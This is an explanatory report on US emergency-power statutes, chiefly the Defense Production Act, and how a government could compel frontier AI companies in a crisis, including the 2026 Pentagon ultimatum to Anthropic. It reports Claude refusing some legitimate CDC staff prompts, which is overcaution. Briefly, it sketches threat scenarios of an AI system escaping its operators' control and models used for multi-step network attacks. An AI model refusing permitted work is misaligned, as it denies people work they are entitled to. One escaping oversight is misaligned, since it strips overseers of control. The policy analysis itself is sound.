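# Emergency powers and the control of AI in a crisis

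## What emergency powers are and how they could reach AI companies

An emergency power is one that a government can use, or use more broadly, only after it finds that an emergency, a war or a threat to national security exists. Legislatures grant these powers in advance because they expect some events to move faster than they can. Until the First World War, US presidents used emergency powers at their own discretion and announced them by proclamation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). Since then, Congress has built up a set of standby statutes whose powers become available when a president declares an emergency. Among other things, these powers let the government seize property, control production, take over transport and communications, and restrict travel.

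Congress wrote most of the relevant statutes with radio stations, steel mills and foreign bank transfers in mind. These laws matter for AI because much of the newer US oversight is voluntary. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that commits them to safety policies, audits and outside evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). If a company refused to cooperate in a crisis, officials would have to rely on existing laws to compel it.

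### From trigger to end

Emergency powers work in steps. An event triggers a declaration of emergency, the declaration makes certain powers available, officials issue orders under those powers, the orders stay in force for a time, and the emergency ends. A hypothetical incident shows how these steps connect.

Suppose a company in Texas sells access to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Over a weekend, a hacking group abroad with ordinary paid accounts uses the model to find and exploit flaws in the control software of water utilities, and eleven towns lose water pressure.

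The trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone can use the power. The president's lawyers turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the usual basis for economic sanctions. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, the threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. These hackers are abroad, so the threat plausibly meets this condition. If they were in Ohio, the lawyers would need another statute.

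The president declares an emergency by signing a proclamation. The National Emergencies Act requires the proclamation to go to Congress immediately and appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (U.S. Code, 2009). The proclamation makes available the powers of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which let the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. It doesn't restrict AI companies by itself, but the Commerce Department could then order a company to suspend every account whose holder is abroad, and order cloud providers to report foreign customers who rent large amounts of computing.

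The order has no end date, so it can last as long as the president keeps the emergency in force, which can be years. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used IEEPA to direct the Commerce Department to make cloud providers check the identity of foreign customers. The emergency behind it dated from April 2015 and concerned malicious cyber activity from abroad, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. A government that wants to act on AI may therefore not need to declare a new emergency if an existing one covers a related subject.

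In the invented case, the utilities repair their software within weeks. The president may then revoke the emergency, Congress may vote to end it, or a court may set the order aside. Otherwise the emergency lapses on its anniversary, though the president can renew it each year by publishing a notice. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as a point of control, describes this reliance on renewal as a weakness of IEEPA for AI, because lasting rules on foreign use of American computers would need a constant state of national emergency, which critics could fairly call overreach.

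Some of the powers that people discuss for AI, such as those in the Defense Production Act and export-control law, require no declaration of national emergency. The president or an agency makes a finding and issues an order, so Congress has no declaration to end.

### Where the checks act

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Some statutes tie the end to an event instead. Section 606(d) of the Communications Act, in the text that a committee of the U.S. Congress recommended, gives the president certain powers over communications during a war or threat of war and for at most six months afterwards. Legislatures weaken sunset clauses by renewing powers in passing. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a short-term spending package extended a major cybersecurity law to 11 December 2026. That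 law is not an emergency power, but the Defense Production Act also has an expiry date, and Congress has extended it many times.

Legislative termination is a vote by which a legislature ends an emergency that the executive has declared, so that whatever depends on the declaration loses its basis. Congress can also change the underlying statute. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may modify or rescind any emergency authority it has delegated. In the water case, Congress could end the emergency and leave IEEPA available for the next one, or it could narrow IEEPA so that no president could use it on AI accounts again. A president can veto either measure.

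Judicial review is a court's power to decide whether an official act is lawful and to set it aside. It applies mainly to the orders, because a judge can compare an order with the statute and the constitution. The Texas company might argue that IEEPA exempts "information" and "informational materials" and that a model's output is both. The law on this is unsettled, even for the transfer of a model itself. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists the claims in an actual suit that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, brought against the US government in 2026. Among them are claims that officials gave no reasoned explanation, retaliated against protected speech, and provided no notice or hearing.

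Courts have less basis for reviewing whether an emergency exists, because neither the National Emergencies Act nor section 606 defines "national emergency". Their rulings also come late. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, expects that a company facing an order with criminal penalties would comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days (Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). A few days may not matter much for a suspended account, but if the company has already had to hand over a copy of its model, a later ruling cannot do much to undo that.

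Officials can also threaten an order without issuing one. Rozenshtein, citing James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, makes the point that the mere availability of a power can be enough leverage. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, for example, reports that a senior defence official promised to use export controls and other executive tools on companies that did not cooperate. If a company gives in before an order is issued, a court has little to review and Congress has nothing to terminate.

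### What a government could take hold of

A frontier AI company has four things that a government might want to control.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, so the weights are an AI company's most valuable asset. They are also the easiest to steal. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government must treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions.

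Computing capacity, by contrast, is huge, visible and expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that international governance of frontier AI could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many developers also rent their computers, so a government can go to the cloud provider without dealing with the developer.

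It is harder for the government to command a company's staff. In November 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* cited a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Defense Production Act to press the chipmaker Nvidia to take back its chief executive. A Pentagon official denied that anyone had proposed it. The act does not let a president make personnel changes at a private company, though an administration official told The Washington Post that it could be used to push Nvidia's production towards less profitable military work. The government also has gentler options. The same act lets agencies hire experts outside the ordinary civil service at higher pay, and export rules forbid Americans to support certain foreign weapons and chip projects without a licence.

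A government can also narrow or widen customers' access to AI models, or reserve that access for itself. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls over frontier AI, describes a problem with narrowing access, which is that allied defenders need the same abilities that make a state want to restrict a model, such as finding software flaws without human help. The paper's first recommendation is that governments publish their criteria and process.

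### Degrees of control

Control over these assets comes in degrees. From lightest to heaviest, they run roughly as follows:

1. Compulsory reporting. The company runs its business as before but must tell the government about training runs, safety tests or who holds the weights. The Biden administration required this in 2023.
2. Priority access. The government's requests go to the front of the queue for the same product that everyone else buys. Rozenshtein regards this authority as well established.
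3. Changed terms of use. The model stays the same, but the company must drop its contractual limits on what the government may do with it.
4. Forced retraining. The company must train the model again so that it no longer refuses certain tasks.
5. Shut-off. The company must stop serving some customers, or all of them, or stop running the model.
6. Seizure. The government takes the weights or the data centres and runs them itself, or makes sure that nobody does.

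The government's legal case weakens considerably from the second step to the fourth. If a company has only sold its model with usage limits, a version without them may be the same product on new terms, or it may be a product the company does not make. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the Defense Production Act arguably favours the government on changed terms, but that a retrained model looks much more like a new product, which the act does not clearly let the government demand. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe (AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026)).

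The ranking is only rough, since a company might well prefer a two-week shutdown to a permanent change in how its model behaves. Seizure is also harder to undo for weights than for buildings. A government can hand back a data centre, but it would copy the weights, and the company could hardly verify afterwards that every copy had been deleted.

### The statutes

Four US laws come up most often when lawyers ask what a president could do to an AI company without new legislation.

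| Law | Trigger | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president judges an action necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence | Put government orders first, require companies to accept them, allocate materials, services and facilities, collect information |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad | Investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national, with an exception for information |
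| Export-control law | The Commerce Department lists an item or user, or tells a company that an export risks a prohibited use | Require a licence to send chips, software or data abroad or show them to foreigners; mostly leaves published material alone |
| Communications Act, section 606 | A proclamation of war, threat of war or, for some of its powers, another national emergency | Close or take over radio stations, wire facilities and certain electronic devices |

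The Defense Production Act has the loosest trigger. Its definition of "national defense", quoted in National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, covers energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. An attack on water utilities would fit that definition. Presidents have used the act for baby formula and for California's electricity supply. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the act has become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. The act's purpose may still limit how the government can use it on AI companies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reads it as a law for securing the supply of critical materials, and concludes that Congress must legislate before the government can broadly regulate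 what models can do.

Export controls are the quickest of the four to apply. On 26 August 2022 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to export certain chips to China and Russia, effective immediately and with no public rulemaking.

Whether section 606 reaches AI companies depends on whether a data centre counts as a "device" in a law about radio signals and navigational aids. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could arguably cover most of the machines that train and run AI, but that a president is unlikely to use it that way. The institute rates the other three as particularly promising for partial oversight. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are far more sceptical. They dismiss IEEPA and the Communications Act in a sentence or two and call the Defense Production Act an unlikely basis for oversight.

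I'd put less weight on this disagreement than the tone suggests.

Ball and Frazier asked whether, in ordinary times, a president could make every company submit new models for testing, while the institute looked for narrower uses, such as conditions on foreign sales. Ball and Frazier's main objection to using the Defense Production Act is that compulsory vetting has little direct connection to a specific, ongoing defence effort. During an attack, that connection would be easy to show, so the objection would be much weaker.

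### Three kinds of crisis

The crisis that a government cites will shape which degree of control it wants.

In an AI-enabled attack, people use a model to do harm, as in the water case. Ball and Frazier cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos, an Anthropic model, could with some reliability carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take humans 20 hours. The natural response to such an attack is to restrict access to the model or shut it off. A government might also act before any damage occurs. Under the Homeland Security Act, the head of the US cybersecurity agency can release extra help once a "significant incident" is likely to occur imminently, and Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model with strong hacking skills would probably qualify.

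In an escape, an AI system acts outside its operators' control. The company may be the first to know and may itself want to stop it. The obvious order is again to shut the system down, but that works only if officials can find every computer running it. This is one reason a government might go straight to data centres and cloud providers.

In a war or a race with a rival state, the government instead wants more from the model, sooner and with fewer limits, so priority access, changed terms, retraining and seizure all become attractive. A race also has no obvious end. Utilities can repair their software, but the rival state, and with it the reason for the emergency, will still be there next year.

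A single crisis could give U.S. officials reasons both to stop AI development and to speed it up. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a scenario in which an American developer wants to halt work for at least a few months because it does not trust its safeguards. While people are still discussing the halt, a foreign power steals the model's weights, probably with an insider's help, and starts building stronger systems. It might lose control of them, or it might keep control and use them for cyber and physical attacks. U.S. officials would then choose which emergency to declare.

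Four questions make it possible to compare such a crisis with the emergencies that governments have already been through:

- What set the power off? This covers the written trigger and the event that officials said had met it.
- What did the power allow, on paper and in the orders that officials actually gave?
- Who could stop it, and did they try?
- How did it end, if it did?

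## The Defense Production Act and the 2023 order on AI reporting

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, so that President Truman could steer metals and factory time towards the military. Four of the act's seven original parts, or titles, have lapsed. The remaining three cover government orders (Title I), government money (Title III), and definitions, information-gathering and agreements with industry (Title VII).

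The act requires no declared emergency. The president mostly needs a link to "national defense", so the act's reach depends on how that phrase is defined. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says the definition covers military and energy production, military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". Congress widened it in 1994 to include preparedness work under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster-relief statute, and in 2003 to include the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The definition doesn't mention AI, but it is broad enough that an explicit mention is hardly necessary. The Institute for Law & AI cites guidance from the committee that coordinates the act's use, under which agencies can issue Title I orders to deal with terrorism, cyberattacks,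 pandemics and catastrophic disasters.

### Title I: government orders

Title I contains two authorities. The priorities authority puts a government order ahead of a company's other orders. The allocation authority lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions.

Agencies use the priorities authority by placing rated orders, which a company must fill before unrated ones. Commerce Department regulations set out two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders take priority over DO orders. The Pentagon uses ratings routinely, including for software and IT services.

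Take a cloud provider that owns 100,000 AI chips. Customers have 90,000 of them under contract and the other 10,000 are idle. The Defense Department sends a DO-rated order for the use of 40,000 chips from 1 March. The provider sells exactly this service, so it has to accept. It would then do the following:

1. It assigns the 10,000 idle chips to the government, which leaves it 30,000 short.
2. It takes those 30,000 from customers whose contracts have no rating. They lose a third of the capacity that the provider had promised them.
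3. It decides which customers to cut. The regulations require it to meet the government's delivery date, but they leave the choice of who loses out largely to the provider.
4. If it needs extra equipment to fill the order, it passes the rating on to its own suppliers, who must then put that equipment ahead of their other work.

The government pays for the service and doesn't own any of the chips. The displaced customers would probably have no claim for damages, because section 707 of the act protects a company from liability for harm that results from obeying an order.

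The choice between a DO and a DX rating matters more when other agencies have already placed rated orders. If 65,000 of the 90,000 contracted chips were already filling DO orders, the provider could supply only the 10,000 idle chips and 25,000 from unrated customers. A new DO order can't displace an earlier one, so the provider would have to decline the 1 March date and offer the earliest date it could manage. With a DX order, it would have to take the missing 5,000 chips from the earlier DO orders.

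A rated order can also slow down an AI company that the government never contacted. Suppose a single developer had rented all 90,000 chips for a 60-day training run. With 60,000 chips left, the run would take about 90 days, assuming speed is proportional to the number of chips.

The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways the government might use Title I of the Defense Production Act as a partial licensing system for AI. Officials could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet safety requirements, or they could order companies that don't meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The institute thinks either use would be unprecedentedly aggressive and is unlikely. The government has nearly always used Title I to get more of something, such as masks and ventilators in 2020.

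Lawyers also disagree about when the government last used the allocation authority. The institute says nobody has used it since the Cold War. Rozenshtein says the Trump and Biden administrations both used it in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic production. The Congressional Research Service at least partly supports Rozenshtein, since it lists allocating scarce medical supplies among the Federal Emergency Management Agency's actions under the act in those years. Either way, there are very few precedents, and none involves computing.

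The regulations give a company limited grounds to refuse a rated order. It may do so if it doesn't supply the item or perform the service, or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. The Commerce Department can override both exceptions. An AI developer that owns its data centres and rents them to nobody could argue that it doesn't sell computing, but the department could direct it to accept the order anyway. These exceptions became a practical concern in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

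Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but executives would take the risk of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that still refused would be in contempt.

### Title II: the lapsed power to take property

Title II of the original act also let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities that the country urgently needed for its defence, in return for compensation. Congress let this power lapse in the 1950s and hasn't restored it.

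As a result, the act no longer gives the president a clear way to take ownership of a data centre or a company's model weights. The government can still get fairly close to owning a data centre, because Title I mentions allocating "facilities", and an order that reserved an entire data centre for government work for a year would leave the owner with little more than legal title. Weights are harder to fit into Title I. Developers of closed models sell access to the model and not the weights, so an order for a copy would demand something the company doesn't supply. A president who wanted outright seizure would need a different statute, or would have to act without one, as Truman did with the steel mills in 1952.

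### Title III: government money

Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that produce things the country needs for its defence. It is less coercive than Title I because companies can turn the money down, but the government can attach conditions to it. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Title III contracts with AI companies could require them to take part in tracking or licensing schemes.

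The government can also buy part of a company. In July 2025 MP Materials, which mines rare earths in the United States, announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which could make the department its largest shareholder. MP Materials' filings cite section 303 of the act, which doesn't explicitly authorise equity investments.

Before spending money under section 303, the president must normally determine that the product is essential to national defence, notify Congress of the shortfall, and get an act of Congress for anything above $50 million. However, the president can waive these requirements during a national emergency, or if they find that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defence. President Biden used the waiver for supply chains in February 2023, and President Trump used it for a series of energy projects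 in April 2026.

He used the act again for petrol in October 2026, when the administration announced up to $150 million in Title III money for refineries. The presidential determination found that petroleum production, refining and logistics were essential to national defence and waived section 303's requirements, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Petrol then averaged $4.29 a gallon, 40% more than a year earlier, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Yet the United States was producing 9.5 million barrels of petrol a day and consuming 8.9 million. Analysts told CBS News that the money would do little in the short run because prices depended on the world oil market and refineries had no spare capacity. Refiners could eventually use it to expand, but it is hard to see a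 defence shortage in those figures. Money under the act was also going to a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

Congress has largely accepted this, appropriating at least $13.1 billion for the act since the 2020 fiscal year, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for 2027. Grabow stresses that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidise industries they favour.

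The petrol case does not show that a president could use Title I just as freely. A refinery that receives a subsidy has no reason to sue, so courts rarely rule on whether the spending is related to defence, whereas an AI company would have good reason to challenge an unwelcome order. But both titles rely on the same definition of national defence, and government lawyers defending an order about AI could cite many past uses of the Act that had much weaker connections to defence and that Congress did not stop.

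### Title VII: information and agreements

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act. The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey industries that matter for defence. A typical survey covers a sector's condition at one point in time. The department last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

In October 2023 President Biden used the same section to impose a continuing reporting duty on AI companies. Section 4.2 of his Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (roughly, powerful general models that could pose serious security risks). Until the department set its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or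 more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

If each of the cloud provider's 100,000 chips could sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, together they would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 29 days. Only a company with a very large budget could have reached that threshold in 2023.

Companies above the threshold had to report on:

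- how they trained the models, and how they protected the training process against theft and interference;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- how the models performed in red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things.

The order also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total power. According to the Commerce Department, companies were reporting by late January 2024. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

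The order didn't use Title I. A company could train and release any model, whatever its test results, as long as it told the government.

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists still argued that Biden had stretched the act. They said the act is about production, not restriction, and that AI wasn't a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considers both arguments legally dubious, and it's probably right, because a duty to report doesn't stop anyone from producing anything and section 705 doesn't require an emergency.

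The history of section 705 gave the critics a better argument. The Commerce Department had used the section for one-off surveys, whereas the AI reports were to continue indefinitely. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that even collecting ordinary industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. His remark has no legal force, but it shows that a Republican president had doubts about much milder uses of section 705 than AI reporting.

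Section 705 covers information that the president needs to enforce or administer the act, so a court might also have asked what the government was doing under the act that required red-team results. The order's stated reason was that the country needed a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI, including for national defence and critical infrastructure. That is plausible for weight security, since a stolen model is a fairly ordinary supply problem. It is less convincing for a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to the public.

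No court decided the matter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Because Biden had created the reporting duty without a vote in Congress, Trump could remove it without one. Rozenshtein points out that the episode still makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the act doesn't apply to AI at all.

Competitors normally risk an antitrust suit if they agree to hold back their products. Section 708, also in Title VII, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for anything they do to carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI companies could use such agreements to share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or even pause or pace the growth of training runs. During the pandemic, FEMA made agreements with medical manufacturers and distributors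 so that they could share information. If AI companies wanted to stop but feared that their rivals would carry on, an approved agreement might work better than an order, as long as every important developer joined. It wouldn't help against foreign companies or those that refused to join.

### The expiry date as a check

Most of the act's powers have had an expiry date since 1950, which in principle gives Congress a regular chance to withdraw or narrow them. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service counted at least 53 renewals since 1950, or roughly one every 17 months.

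Congress has let the act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The first lapse covered the whole Gulf War, so in January 1991 President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that relied on other statutes for military orders. The second coincided with a government shutdown and ended with the same law that reopened the government. That lapse happened because Congress couldn't agree on a budget, not because it had decided that presidents shouldn't have the powers.

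Since then Congress has renewed the act for short periods. The November 2025 law extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. Another stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026, so a member who wanted to end the president's powers over industry would have had to vote against funding the government. In the text from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the renewal is a single sentence between provisions on food aid and chemical-safety fees. The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the president signed it on 2 September.

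Some parts of the act never expire, including the protection from liability and the power to approve voluntary agreements. If the other parts expired, a company wouldn't necessarily be free of its existing obligations, because the act preserves contracts and commitments made before then. A rated contract signed on 10 December would probably remain in force after a lapse on the 11th.

The House has a more serious reform in H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0. These are the changes that would matter most to an AI company, drawn from the Congressional Research Service's overview and from the bill as its sponsors introduced it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026):

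| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a Title I order | The president deems it "necessary or appropriate" | The president deems it necessary |
| Emergency | No declaration needed | A declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, for some or all Title I orders |
| Control of a civilian market | No fixed time limit | One year, plus up to 180 days |
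| Information from companies | Whatever is necessary or appropriate, at the president's discretion | Whatever is necessary, with no sensitive personal data |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Lawsuits against government action | Ordinary federal courts | Only the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit |
| Government shareholdings | Not mentioned | Below 15% of a company |
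| Expiry | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |

The emergency condition is the most important change, and it is unclear how much of Title I it covers. The Congressional Research Service reads it as covering Title I generally, but the sponsors wrote it into subsection 101(b), which concerns control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. If the condition applies only to that subsection, the president would need a declared emergency to ration chips across the economy, but not to send a rated order to one cloud provider or one AI company.

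Even on the broader reading, the condition might not restrain a president much. The bill refers to "a national emergency declared by the President" and doesn't require a new one, so the 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity might be enough for an order about AI and hacking. The condition would still help a little, because Congress could vote to terminate the declaration.

Other parts of the bill would make the act easier to use. The president could waive regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies, and section 303 projects above the notification threshold would no longer need an act of Congress. A new subcommittee on emerging technology would study how AI and other fields affect national defence. The bill would remove the emergency waivers in Title III, but it would let officials below the president make many of the decisions.

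A company challenging an order would have to start in an appeals court in Washington, with no choice of judge or region. That could produce a final ruling faster. It would also prevent the company from seeking a temporary restraining order from a local trial judge, which lawyers expect to be an AI company's first step.

By mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. Representative Warren Davidson, the lead sponsor, also offered the reforms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress still hadn't finished in late October. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), one likely outcome of the December deadline is another stopgap into January or March 2027. Congress could easily use it to extend the act, changing only the expiry date.

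## The Pentagon's 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which insisted on two restrictions on the military's use of its Claude models. The department never issued an order under the act. Instead it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and two courts have since disagreed about whether it could.

### The two restrictions

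US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to block a forbidden use.

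In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's position general policy and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract within 180 days.

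Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that mistakes could be grave. Better models might remove this objection, but the surveillance objection would remain without new law.

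Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

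The Pentagon soon seemed to lose interest in the second option. On Thursday its spokesman, Sean Parnell, publicly repeated the deadline and mentioned only ending the partnership and applying the supply chain label, as AP noted. Amodei refused the same day, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted. In the private emails he had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

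On Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He said that if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as answering customers' emails.

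Agencies began to comply that day. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among those that cancelled or suspended their use of Claude, and over a hundred business customers asked Anthropic how they would be affected. The formal letters, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

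### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

Hegseth's threat almost certainly concerned Title I, which covers government orders. What he could have achieved with it depends on what he would have ordered.

The government's legal position was strongest on priority access, but priority wouldn't have helped Hegseth, who already had access to Claude. He objected to the terms, and a priority rating doesn't by itself change them.

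**Supply without the usage limits.** The government could have tried to get Claude without usage limits in two ways. The first was a rated order for Claude on the Pentagon's own terms. Anthropic could have refused under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), on the ground that it doesn't supply Claude without limits or that the Pentagon wouldn't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department could have overridden either objection. The second was the allocation authority, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. Baker thinks this is the kind of broad language that government lawyers slip into a bill when nobody is paying attention.

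Both routes lead to an argument about what Anthropic sells. The government would say that Claude without the limits is the same model with the same weights. Evidence in the later court case supports this, since the copies of Claude on military systems were static and Anthropic had no control over them. An order to drop the limits would have released the Pentagon from its promise to follow them without changing any software.

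Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service, and that it doesn't offer anyone a version of Claude for autonomous killing. This argument has some substance. A company that certifies a battery for temperate climates isn't selling an Arctic battery, even if the hardware is identical, and Amodei objected to the weapons use because Claude was not fit for it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government.

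Removing the contractual limits might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted. Claude's behaviour also comes from its training, and a model can refuse a request that its licence permits. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. If Claude had still refused to help select targets after the limits were removed, the Pentagon would have needed more than a change to the contract.

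**Forced retraining.** The government would have been asking for a product that doesn't exist yet. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security both hold that the act can make a company accept orders for products it doesn't ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress should have written such a sweeping power down clearly if it wanted one. The major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that powers of vast importance need clear authorisation from Congress, supports his view. The government's one textual argument is that the act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, which could cover retraining Claude.

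The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request because he thought it was asking for a power that Congress had chosen not to give. Rozenshtein points out that the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic, since the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion. He still thinks courts might balk at making a company build something so at odds with its own product.

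Retraining would also raise a free-speech question that no court has settled. If a developer's choices about what its model will and won't do are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, then making Anthropic remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would force it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far this protection extends. A model that answers questions from the public looks more like a publisher than one that sorts drone footage for an air force, so Anthropic's speech claim would probably have been weakest in the military setting, where the Pentagon wanted the change.

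### Whether a supplier may set conditions

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress decides what those forces may lawfully do, while Amodei was not elected. Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the two restrictions protected nobody and only established that the department needed a supplier's permission.

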